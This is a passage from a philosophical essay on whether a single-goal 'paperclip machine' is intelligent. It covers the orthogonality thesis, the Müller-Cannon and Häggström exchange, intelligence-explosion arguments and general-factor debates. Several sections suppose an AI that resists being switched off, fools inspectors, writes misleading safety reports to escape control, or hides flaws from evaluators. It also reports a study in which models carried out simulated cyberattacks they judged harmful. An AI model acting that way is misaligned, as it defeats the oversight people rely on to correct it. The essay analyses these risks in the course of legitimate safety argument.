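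Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) present stronger evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* because they changed what a model did. They gave a language model programming tasks with several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. The combined output of 122 attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier in the text, encoded the next step. The researchers could usually translate this encoding into an English description before the model began writing the step. When they copied the encoding from a Python program into a C++ program, the model wrote C++ code for the same step in up to 96 per cent of cases. In another experiment, they made 250 heads draw information from the instructions for a different task, and the model switched to that task's next step about 94 per cent of the time.

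Someone could still claim that the model wanted to avoid checking for palindromes and always failed, but they would now have to find the part of the model that turns this wish into its opposite, and researchers can test whether such a part exists. However, the steps came from the researchers' instructions, so the experiment is evidence about goals that people gave the model, not about any final goal it might have.

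Sen Sharma and colleagues say that whether they found a goal depends on what a goal is. As it works, the model repeatedly rereads its instructions, compares them with what it has written and works out what is left, rather than keeping one record of its aim. It therefore has no goal under theories that require a single intention lasting until the job is done, but it does have one under the philosopher Jerry Fodor's standard, which requires only an explicit representation that causes the behaviour. Supporters of either view can accept every result, so their disagreement is largely about the meaning of the word "goal".

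Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively from either a system's behaviour or its internal workings, partly because it is unclear which internal states should count as goals. They are right that calling a system goal-directed still takes some interpretation, but people who know which component causes which action have much less room to disagree than people who have only watched its behaviour.

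### Whether the frame has to be human

A train's speed depends on whether it is measured from the platform or from a moving car, but not on what anybody thinks. Similarly, the results of the methods for finding goals depend on the chosen variables, candidate goals and starting probabilities. With the same inputs, a computer with no theory of mind would get the same posterior for the thermostat as we did.

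The comparison isn't perfect, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a rule for converting goal-directedness. Observers must also get their frames from somewhere, and humans may think of paperclips as a possible goal only because they use them. But an observer whose frame leaves out paperclips will predict the factory's behaviour badly, so Martians who had never seen a paperclip could discover that they needed to count small bent pieces of wire.

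An agent's goals are harder to identify without human judgement when the agent often fails to achieve them. Suppose a man says he wants to give up smoking but buys cigarettes every morning. He may want to stop but lack self-control, or he may want to smoke but like to sound sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so human observers may not all interpret behaviour alike. Facts about the man's brain might settle the question, but they might also show several conflicting processes, none of which is clearly what he wants.

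The paperclip machine's goal depends much less on interpretation. The machine chooses whichever option makes the most clips, and changes its plans when another option would make more. A Martian with no concept of wanting wouldn't have to decide whether the machine likes clips, but would still need to mention clips to predict what it will do next.

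## Definitions under which a goal-maximising agent is not intelligent

Someone can agree that a paperclip-maximising machine is extremely good at getting paperclips but still deny that it is intelligent. Their definition of intelligence may also require an agent to question its goals, understand what people mean, get along with other minds or care about what is good. These requirements exclude different agents, and the machine could meet some of them without becoming any less dangerous.

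### What the orthogonality thesis claims

All of these definitions are stricter than the one behind Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental intelligence, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. One of his examples is an agent that only wants to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

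The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

If intelligence is only instrumental, the orthogonality thesis is easy to believe, because an agent can search for the best plan in the service of any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of an alien who offers to pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a lot of them without special difficulty, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake presumably could too. This shows that planning for paperclips is no harder than planning for anything else, but not that a mind capable of such planning could want nothing but paperclips, since the people in the example want many other things.

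Bostrom avoided the word "rational" because some philosophers use it to mean more than skill at planning and choosing means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be a superb planner either way. So someone who thinks it is irrational to want only paperclips can still accept the orthogonality thesis.

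### Reflecting on goals

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that the thesis is true of instrumental intelligence. They deny that it can support the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's survival, which they reconstruct roughly as follows:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
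3. So superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" changes its meaning between steps 1 and 2. Step 1 concerns general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities and more. They think this includes the ability to reflect on goals, so a generally intelligent agent might well give up a bad goal. Step 2 is true only of instrumental intelligence. If the two steps use different senses of the word, the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, step 2 covers only part of what a superintelligent machine would have.

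Müller and Cannon give the example of an adult playing chess with a young child. The adult may let the child win, because the point of the game was for both of them to enjoy it, or may stop playing to deal with something more important. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding which goals matter and may give up a battle to win the war.

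These examples show flexible thinking, but they don't clearly show anyone revising a final goal. The general wanted to win the war all along, and the adult presumably cared about the child before the game started. The paperclip machine could be just as flexible, closing a profitable factory today to have ten next year.

A definition that requires the ability to reflect on final goals would exclude chess programs, and probably dogs. It would also exclude AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, because its equations don't allow it to change what it is rewarded for. Most adults would meet the requirement, even if they seldom use the ability. A firm would meet it if its owners could ask whether the business was worth running.

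Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. People who accept both steps of the argument suppose that this machine could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. They suppose it could also realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they think it could not conclude that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why it could reach the first two conclusions but not the others.

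The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent machine could consider anything a human can, but becoming more intelligent makes an agent less likely to conclude something false, such as that the moon consists of green cheese. Häggström thinks the machine might also reject "killing all humans has negative utility" as false, since to this machine "utility" means games won.

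That reply is not very convincing, because a machine that understood English would know that people who condemn killing aren't talking about Go. Häggström gives a better one. Suppose the sentence has a fixed meaning, such as "killing everyone would reduce the world's total pleasure minus suffering". The machine could easily find out that this is true, but it would carry on as before because it doesn't care about that total. On this view, the machine can think any thought, but only thoughts that bear on winning change what it does.

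Müller and Cannon consider four explanations for why a generally intelligent agent might keep a bad goal. The agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They argue that all four explanations conflict with experience, since people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

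Häggström rejects two of these explanations. A machine that couldn't reflect on its goals would lack an ability that humans have, so it wouldn't be superintelligent. Nor could a machine adopt a new goal and fail to act on it, because he defines an AI's "goal" as whatever it acts towards. He is less sure whether a machine that could reflect on its final goal would do so. People seem to reflect on their lives more than other animals do, so a superintelligent machine might reflect even more, but this may depend on its design.

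His case therefore relies mostly on Bostrom's argument that the machine would rarely revise its final goal, because it would judge any new goal by the number of paperclips. There are exceptions, however. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the machine's code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the machine obeys, the other AI will maintain a heap of paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain:

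Paperclips if it refuses: about 0

Paperclips if it obeys: 10¹⁷

The machine obeys, reflecting on its final goal and rewriting it entirely for the sake of paperclips. So a definition that only requires an agent to be able to reflect on and revise its goals doesn't exclude the machine. The definition would also have to require the agent to judge its goals by some standard other than the goals it already has.

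The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't see that another goal was worthier. Häggström answered that, in that case, its goal had always been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier to do. He admits that this is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is part of what they were arguing about.

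Müller and Cannon's appeal to experience shows that intelligence and reflection can go together, which Bostrom doesn't deny. They also say that people often reflect when their goals conflict. Somebody brought up to count grains of sand would still get hungry, lonely and bored, so they would have reasons to question the counting. The paperclip machine has only one final goal, so nothing conflicts with it. Müller and Cannon could reply that no mind with such broad abilities would have only one final goal. They may be right, but we can't establish that by analysing the word "intelligence".

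Müller and Cannon also doubt that purely instrumental intelligence could threaten humanity, because a chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. Once a machine can identify electricity and money as useful for winning, they think it is already on the way to general intelligence. Häggström sees no need for a second sense of "intelligence", since he can't think of any aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal. If he is right, both steps of the argument can use the instrumental sense. Müller and Cannon still accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

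### Understanding what people mean

In her debate with Stuart Russell, Melanie Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine must understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. Her Quanta Magazine article *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes machines that don't. In one example, a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions with the front bumper. The vacuum cleaner responded by always driving backwards.

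It is reasonable to call the vacuum cleaner unintelligent because it did not know what the programmer wanted. Chess programs also fail this requirement, while people and firms usually meet it. But the paperclip machine would meet it too, because it would know that nobody who asked for paperclips wanted the whole earth turned into them.

A commenter on *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* compares such a machine to a person who finds they want something other than what their parents wanted them to want, and sticks with it. The requirement excludes the machine only if understanding a wish includes wanting to fulfil it, which would mean that a burglar who ignores a "keep out" sign doesn't understand it.

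Flint might not call a company intelligent if it pursued a short-sighted, rigid goal very effectively, but he thinks the word suits the way a dog or a horse bonds with him. Many English speakers might agree. But the company's lawyers and advertisers probably understand what people want much better than the dog does, so the dog's advantage must be something else, such as affection.

Russell's worry also applies to a machine that understands us. He thinks it is very difficult to write down in advance a single objective that covers everything people value. A machine that understood what its builders meant might still pursue what they wrote. To be safe, it would have to care about what they meant, and Mitchell's requirement doesn't ensure that it would.

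Mitchell also writes that human intelligence is deeply connected with goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture. She finds nothing in psychology or neuroscience to support the idea of a superintelligence that has no goals until people insert them. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would more likely have to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing.

Whether this claim is true doesn't depend on how "intelligent" is defined. Bostrom could accept much of it, since he says his thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent machine a particular goal would be easy. The claim also doesn't imply that the machine's goals would be good, because swindlers have a social and cultural upbringing too.

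### Getting along with other minds

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who wrote *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), objects to the idea that intelligence consists in maximising anything. According to Harvard's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he views intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future. The paperclip machine meets that definition, so he needs a further reason to think intelligence works differently from the machine.

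He offers one in a chapter of the book, Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, where he argues that nothing can survive for long in an interdependent world by maximising a single quantity. Evolution has repeatedly joined simpler organisms into larger ones whose parts rely on each other, as when single cells formed animals. Agüera y Arcas also argues that people don't maximise a single quantity. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people to choose between gambles in which a larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. For example:

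7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00: 7/24 × 5.00 ≈ $1.46 on average

8 chances in 24 of winning $4.75: 8/24 × 4.75 ≈ $1.58 on average

11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00: 11/24 × 4.00 ≈ $1.83 on average

When two gambles were close together, like the first two here, people generally chose the larger prize. But when they compared the first and last gambles, they chose the better odds. They therefore preferred each gamble to the next one down the list, but the last to the first. Nobody can represent such preferences by giving each gamble a single value, because the values would have to fall at each step down the list, yet the last would have to be higher than the first.

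So a definition that counts only maximisers as intelligent would exclude humans. That doesn't show that a maximiser can't be intelligent, and someone might well see going round in circles as a weakness. Agüera y Arcas says that if intelligence were the relentless maximisation of some quantity, people would be right to fear extinction.

Agüera y Arcas's argument about survival is a prediction. A machine that destroyed the farms and power stations it relied on would soon stop making paperclips, but a machine that could foresee this would maintain them for as long as it needed them. He thinks AI systems depend on people and their culture even more than people themselves do. That is plausible for today's systems, but Bostrom's machine eventually runs everything itself.

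One could also define intelligence as requiring theory of mind. This would exclude chess programs, but not most people or firms, or the paperclip machine. A confidence trickster needs to understand other people at least as well as a nurse does. Agüera y Arcas points out that AI can model every aspect of human behaviour, including jealousy and possessiveness, and needs to do so to deal with us.

A stricter definition might require an agent to cooperate. In research by Agüera y Arcas's group, mentioned in an announcement of a talk at Harvard, artificial agents that modelled one another cooperated more than classical game theory would suggest. This is some evidence that understanding others and treating them well go together, though perhaps only when agents can gain from each other. A machine that didn't need people would have less reason to cooperate with them. Even mutual dependence can be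 bad for one side. Agüera y Arcas mentions battery chickens, which farmers keep in huge numbers but which fare badly.

### Knowing what is good

The most demanding definition requires an intelligent agent to know what is good and act on that knowledge. Immanuel Kant thought that more rational beings would understand morality better and be more strongly motivated to follow it. David Hume thought that belief could not move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, the paperclip machine could believe that its work was wrong and carry on because it had no desire to do right.

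Häggström lists what would have to be true for the machine to reform itself just by being intelligent. There would have to be objective moral truths, which is what moral realists believe. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and any such agent that knew them would have to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true. Suppose someone gives each part a probability of 0.6 and treats the parts as independent. Then the probability of all three is

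0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why someone can be fairly confident of moral realism and still doubt that intelligence would make a machine good. Häggström concludes that this possibility lowers the risk from superintelligent AI but does not remove it.

Bostrom thinks his thesis could be true even if moral truths are motivating. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, as when an addict steals from his mother knowing it is wrong. Or it might plan perfectly but lack a faculty it needs to understand moral truths fully. This second suggestion is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, since a machine that outperforms people in practically every field should outperform them in ethics. He could reply that the thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, but then he would again face Müller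 and Cannon's complaint that "intelligence" has two senses.

Müller and Cannon suggest that defenders of the thesis might claim that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. They think anyone who holds this view should say so openly, and would then be unable to discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he doubts moral realism yet discusses ethics almost every day. His reply is reasonable, since two people who both want less suffering can argue about how to reduce it without agreeing that their aim is objectively right.

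If the definition of intelligence required good motives, the paperclip machine would not count as intelligent. Neither would a brilliant fraudster, a chess program, or a firm whose managers cared only about profit. Ordinary people would not count either whenever they knew what they ought to do and didn't do it.

An agent that met this requirement might still be dangerous to humans. Bostrom considers the possibility that pleasure is the only thing that matters morally. If that were true, a superintelligent machine that knew it and acted on it would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggests a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that conclusion.

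There are also possibilities between Bostrom's thesis and the Tall Order. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we ask where an agent would end up if it kept revising its goals. Nobody knows the answer. The agent might be able to settle on almost any goal, as Bostrom's thesis suggests, or every agent might arrive at the one goal that morality prescribes. Häggström adds that there might be a limited number of stable goals, in which case the agent's starting point would matter a great deal.

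### Renaming the machine and predicting what it will do

If intelligence is defined to require good aims, the paperclip machine is not intelligent, but it would still buy the railway and lie to the inspectors. The definition changes only what people call the machine. But someone who says "nothing intelligent would behave like that" may also mean that no mind could plan so well without reflection, sympathy or good aims. That is a claim about the world, and if it were true, nobody could ever build the paperclip machine.

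It is easy to slip from the stipulation to the claim:

1. By definition, anything intelligent has good aims.
2. This machine outplans everyone, so it is intelligent.
3. So this machine has good aims.

Step 1 uses the new sense of "intelligent" and step 2 uses the old one. Müller and Cannon think the argument that AI threatens humanity has the same fault.

*Persuasive Definitions* (Stevenson, 1938) helps to explain why such definitions are attractive. It describes definitions that change what a word describes while keeping the feelings people attach to it. In Stevenson's example, a community admires "cultured" people, who are well read and know about the arts. Someone who cares more about imagination then announces that the real meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. In effect, he is asking people to admire imagination by giving it a name they already admire. Stevenson noticed that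 words like "real" and "true" are often a sign of a persuasive definition.

Flint reports that Mitchell used the phrase "truly intelligent". If "intelligent" is a thick concept, one that evaluates as well as describes, then denying that the paperclip machine is intelligent is a way of refusing to admire it. Another commenter on Flint's essay called "intelligence" an "applause light", a word used mainly to win approval. This may explain some of the appeal of Mitchell's definition, but it is unfair to her argument as a whole, which also draws on psychologists' findings about human minds. Defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals can be persuasive in the same way, because it invites us to admire anything that is good at reaching its goals.

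*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "intelligence" for pursuing a goal and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal is worth pursuing, so the paperclip machine would be intelligent but unwise. Using two words is clearer than arguing over the meaning of one, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could be that intelligent without any wisdom. *Architectural Wisdom* argues that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false, which won't persuade anyone who already rejects the thesis.

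Much of the evidence that ability and good aims go together comes from living things. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence and its values evolved together. This is a good reason to doubt that animals have a general planning ability that could serve any goal. But evolved values include whatever helped an animal's ancestors, such as a taste for killing prey. Bostrom agrees that an evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, and perhaps about cooperation if its species were social. He denies that an artificial mind would have to care about any of these. We can't settle this by studying animals alone, because they all evolved.

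Experiments on AI systems at the UK AI Security Institute also provide some evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that a model often carried out a simulated cyberattack even though, when asked separately about the same circumstances, it said that the attack would harm real people. Most of the other models they tested did the same. A system that can recognise an act as harmful therefore won't necessarily refrain from it. One newer model from the same developer never attacked in these experiments, which might suggest that conduct improves with ability, but it also showed more signs of suspecting that it was being tested.

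These models are not paperclip machines, and their developers had trained them to behave well, so the experiments can't show what a highly capable system would do without such training. They do count against the idea that moral understanding is enough for good conduct. It could still be true that more capable systems usually have better aims, which is compatible with Bostrom's thesis because the thesis only concerns what is possible. But "usually" might not be enough. If people built ten very powerful machines, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of having good aims, the chance that all ten did would be

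0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one did not.

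## Whether a system's power depends on what it is called

Deciding that the paperclip machine is not intelligent would not make it easier to stop. Many people who worry about powerful AI therefore think the definition of intelligence hardly matters. They care about a system's power, meaning what it can bring about, and that doesn't depend on what the system is called.

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all are engines because they turn another kind of energy into motion. Likewise, they call anything intelligent if it does the work of intelligence, which they take to be predicting and steering. The stock market predicts short-term share prices across very many companies better than any individual can, because anyone who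 spots a mistake can get rich by correcting it. The chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. The two work very differently from each other, and neither works much like a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares say that "words are just words", so they don't object if other people use "intelligence" differently.

Intelligence has no agreed unit like the watt, but people can tell that the chess program Stockfish will probably win its next game against a human without giving it an overall intelligence score.

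### A claim about the paperclip machine, rewritten

Yudkowsky has long advised people who are stuck on a word to stop using it and say what they expect to happen, much as Chalmers does with verbal disputes. We can try this on a typical claim:

A superintelligent machine that wanted paperclips would stop anyone from switching it off.

Without "superintelligent" and "wanted", it might become:

A machine that always chooses the action it expects to produce the most paperclips would stop anyone from switching it off if it predicted its engineers' plans better than they predicted its plans and had some way to act on its predictions.

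The reason for believing the claim still holds, because a machine that is switched off makes no clips. The practical worry remains too. Someone who thinks that nothing so single-minded could be intelligent can't object to the second version on that ground. They would have to say which of its conditions no machine could meet, or why a machine that met them all would still let people switch it off. The second version also avoids Müller and Cannon's complaint that the usual argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, because it doesn't use the word. Their doubt about whether such a capable machine would keep such a simple goal remains, but it is now a doubt about what machines will do.

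The second version is harder to support because it requires evidence about how well the machine predicts its engineers. Somebody defending the first might cite the machine's brilliant factories as proof that it was superintelligent, then conclude that it would outwit its engineers. A machine could be superb at laying out factories and poor at judging people, like the one that overestimated its chance of fooling the inspectors and averaged 680 clips instead of 1,000.

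### An explosion without intelligence

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) points out that this argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, and then restates it without that assumption.

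The new version requires a capacity, G, that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. People must also be able to create a system with more of G than they have. There must also be some capacity we care about, H, that rises if G rises far enough. Chalmers suggests that G might be programming ability and H some particular kind of reasoning.

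Suppose we give human programming ability the value 1, and people write a program with an ability of 1.1. If every program can write a successor that is better by the same proportion, ability after n generations is 1.1ⁿ:

1.1⁴⁸ ≈ 97

1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107

So it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times human ability. Chalmers accepts that the gains might shrink instead. If the first generation improves by 10 per cent, the second by 5 per cent, the third by 2.5 per cent and so on, ability never gets much beyond where it started:

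1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Whether an explosion happens depends on which of these patterns is closer to the truth, and renaming G wouldn't change that. Even if the pattern favours an explosion, a disaster might prevent it, or people might decide not to build the next system.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to ours, but he thinks the gains will shrink because good ideas become harder to find. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States for each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

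Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's evidence for steady gains. Chalmers suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was enough to separate designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, because plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

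Chalmers could avoid shifting between meanings of "intelligence" by talking about design ability throughout. But, as Thorstad says, it isn't clear that Turing's machines had any design ability, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than most people. Removing the word "intelligence" makes the missing evidence easier to see, but it doesn't make the example work.

The time each generation takes matters too. If every generation took two years, 49 of them would take 98 years, and if each took a month they would take about four. If the first took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, there would be infinitely many within four years, at least on paper:

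2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth of this last kind, which becomes infinite at a definite date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. People can pursue these disagreements about research and machines without agreeing on what intelligence is.

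The claim that H rises with G needs separate support. Chalmers says we care about an explosion because we care about particular capacities, such as doing science, making weapons, taking over the world or being happy. He thinks scientific ability is more likely than happiness to improve along with programming ability. He also warns that abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines. His argument still works if they go together in just one type of system that we could build, or if better designers are better at creating other systems that have H.

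### Whether abilities go together

We don't need any concept of intelligence to list the things a machine has done. But to predict that it will be good at a task it has never tried, we need some reason to think that the abilities it has shown tend to occur with the ability the new task requires.

In people, many abilities do. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise these correlations with a quantity called *g*, for general intelligence. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5 and somebody scores two standard deviations above average on the first, our best guess is that she will score one above average on the second:

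0.5 × 2 = 1

Positive correlations between test scores don't show that one underlying ability is responsible. For example, memory, speed and carefulness could vary independently and by the same amount. If one test measures memory plus speed, another speed plus carefulness, and a third memory plus carefulness, any two tests share one of their two abilities, so their correlation is 0.5. A statistician could summarise the results with a single general factor, although no ability contributes to all three tests.

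The general factor would still help us predict people's scores. But suppose an engineer built a machine with an enormous memory and ordinary speed and carefulness. It would do very well on the two tests that involve memory and no better than average on the other. Anyone who used the human correlations to predict its score on that test would badly overestimate it.

Language models are a more relevant group than people for forecasts about language models. In 2024 the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that scores on different tests were also positively correlated across hundreds of language models, and that a general factor fitted the results. This is fair evidence that abilities were correlated in the models of that time. But models differ greatly in size and training, which can produce correlations that disappear when similar models are compared. For example, children aged five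 to fifteen who spell better also jump further, mostly because they are older, so spelling is a very poor guide to which of two fifteen-year-olds will jump further.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because they expect AI systems to be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others that seem no harder. Some image-recognition programs, for example, change their answer when somebody alters a picture in a way no human can see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that these programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't detect, whereas critics have taken the changed answers as proof that the programs never understood the pictures. People also make absurd mistakes about optical illusions, but nobody concludes from this that people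 lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter define intelligence, but think there is no principled way to turn it into a single number. They conclude that we can't infer from one bizarre failure that a system lacks general intelligence, or from a high IQ score that it has broad abilities.

That is right about single tests, but we can learn more from a varied record. If someone picks a hundred tasks at random from a large pool and a system completes them all, it will very probably complete the next one picked from that pool. But it is hard to know whether a new task, such as deceiving an inspector, belongs in the pool.

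Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" suggests a single technology, though people apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, match faces or are said to identify criminals from photographs. The shared name can make it easy to miss that one program's excellence at predicting protein shapes gives us no reason to trust a different program that judges faces. Bender's point is weaker against a forecast about one system that has already done many different things, since that forecast can rest on the system's record instead of its name.

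Uneven abilities don't make a machine safe. To escape human control, the paperclip machine would only have to be better than people at whatever they relied on to control it. If it could write convincing safety reports and break into computers, it could be dangerous without being able to fold a shirt. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report a similar warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that people who expect a machine to become roughly human in every respect before it surpasses us may be caught off guard.

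### One intelligence or many

Oldenburg and colleagues trace many disagreements about AI to the question of whether intelligence is one thing. Those they call realists think intelligence is a single capacity that we could measure in any system. Pluralists think it is many capacities, each tied to a context, with no common scale.

The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same results. When GPT-4 did well in many fields, Bubeck and colleagues thought it could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell had earlier warned against treating narrow successes as first steps towards something general. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The analogy depends on our knowing that no tree reaches the moon. We don't know in advance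 how far a particular way of building AI will go, so the disagreement is partly about results nobody has seen yet.

Oldenburg and colleagues also discuss abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose a test asks for sums with ten-digit answers and counts an answer as right only if every digit is. If a model gets each digit right with the probability on the left, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is on the right:

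0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

A modest improvement in accuracy on each digit takes the model from nearly always getting sums wrong to usually getting them right. Pluralists can fairly say that this jump comes from how the test is marked. But the jump is real for someone who needs correct sums, because a nearly right answer is no use to her. We should choose the measure based on which outcome we want to predict.

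Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if pluralism counts every way of thinking that suits its environment as intelligent, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word distinguishes very little. They suggest that other properties might then be more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. Asking how dangerous a system is comes close to asking directly about its power.

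Oldenburg and colleagues use "realism" for the view that intelligence is real and is one thing, but they note that either claim could be true without the other. Planning, persuasion and hacking might be three real abilities with nothing interesting in common. A machine that had all three would be just as hard to control as one in which a single ability underlay them. Pluralists tend to worry more about harms in particular settings, such as biased algorithms in criminal justice, while realists worry more about superintelligence, but neither set of worries follows from how many intelligences there are. Pluralism does make it less likely that one improvement would produce all the dangerous abilities together, so pluralists have good reason to worry less about a sudden intelligence explosion.

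The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that arguments for an intelligence explosion don't need to treat intelligence as a Platonic quantity, something that exists apart from the things that have it. He was answering the charge that they do, and compared intelligence to strength. Different measures of strength are correlated, so we can sensibly call one person stronger than another without believing in a pure Strength that both share. One of his readers argued that *g* likewise requires nothing beyond the correlations it summarises.

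Another reader asked why every ability should have a superhuman version, and whether that included toenails and a talent for buying winning lottery tickets. The best answer in the discussion was that when performance varies along a scale, it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped at the top. Lotteries are an exception because their designers make sure that skill doesn't help. A third reader agreed that Platonism was a distraction, but pointed out that Alexander had shown only that intelligence could increase, not that it would explode.

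Alexander's comparison answers the charge of Platonism and also illustrates the problem with forecasts about machines, which is that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. A person who can lift a very heavy weight can probably throw a ball a long way, but a forklift truck lifts more than any human and can't throw at all. To use the forklift safely, we need to know what it can lift, without having to decide whether it is "really strong".

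### Whether people are afraid of their own reflection

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao says he thinks the special fear of AI comes from imagining "super" versions of human traits. In his account, people regard their ability to think a couple of moves ahead as part of intelligence. When they learn that a program playing the board game Go can think much further ahead, they infer that a superintelligence with superhuman intentions could exist. Rao replies that a printed bus schedule arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead, and nobody is afraid of it.

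This is a good objection to measuring intelligence by counting moves. But Stockfish changes its plan whenever its opponent does something unexpected, while a bus schedule stays the same when a road floods. We can easily observe this difference and describe it without attributing any human traits to Stockfish.

Rao also argues that talk of superintelligence makes sense only if there is "something it is like" to be the system, the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for conscious experience. He says an infant's experience begins as confusion and becomes coherent as the child grows, because there is an actual world to experience and the child learns to tell itself apart from everything else. Rao thinks a model trained on text and pictures from the internet has had nothing comparable. He is more willing to believe that a robot could, but he thinks such a robot is about as likely to ever pose a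 special danger as ghosts are to be real.

One reply is that things without experience often do harm. A smallpox virus presumably has no experiences, but smallpox killed people whatever they believed about its intentions. A chess program can likewise search for and find a winning move without experiencing anything. If a machine found a way to make paperclips that involved cutting off a city's electricity, and acted on it, the city would lose power whether or not the machine was conscious.

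Rao could agree with all of this. He accepts that drones may kill people and that trading programs may lose billions, and he regards these as normal engineering risks. The disagreement is about whether normal engineering would be enough for a machine like the one that makes paperclips. A bridge doesn't learn what its inspectors are looking for and hide its cracks, but a machine that predicted their decisions and chose its actions accordingly would make inspection less reliable. That is a reason to treat such a machine differently from a bridge, even if it is neither conscious nor malicious.

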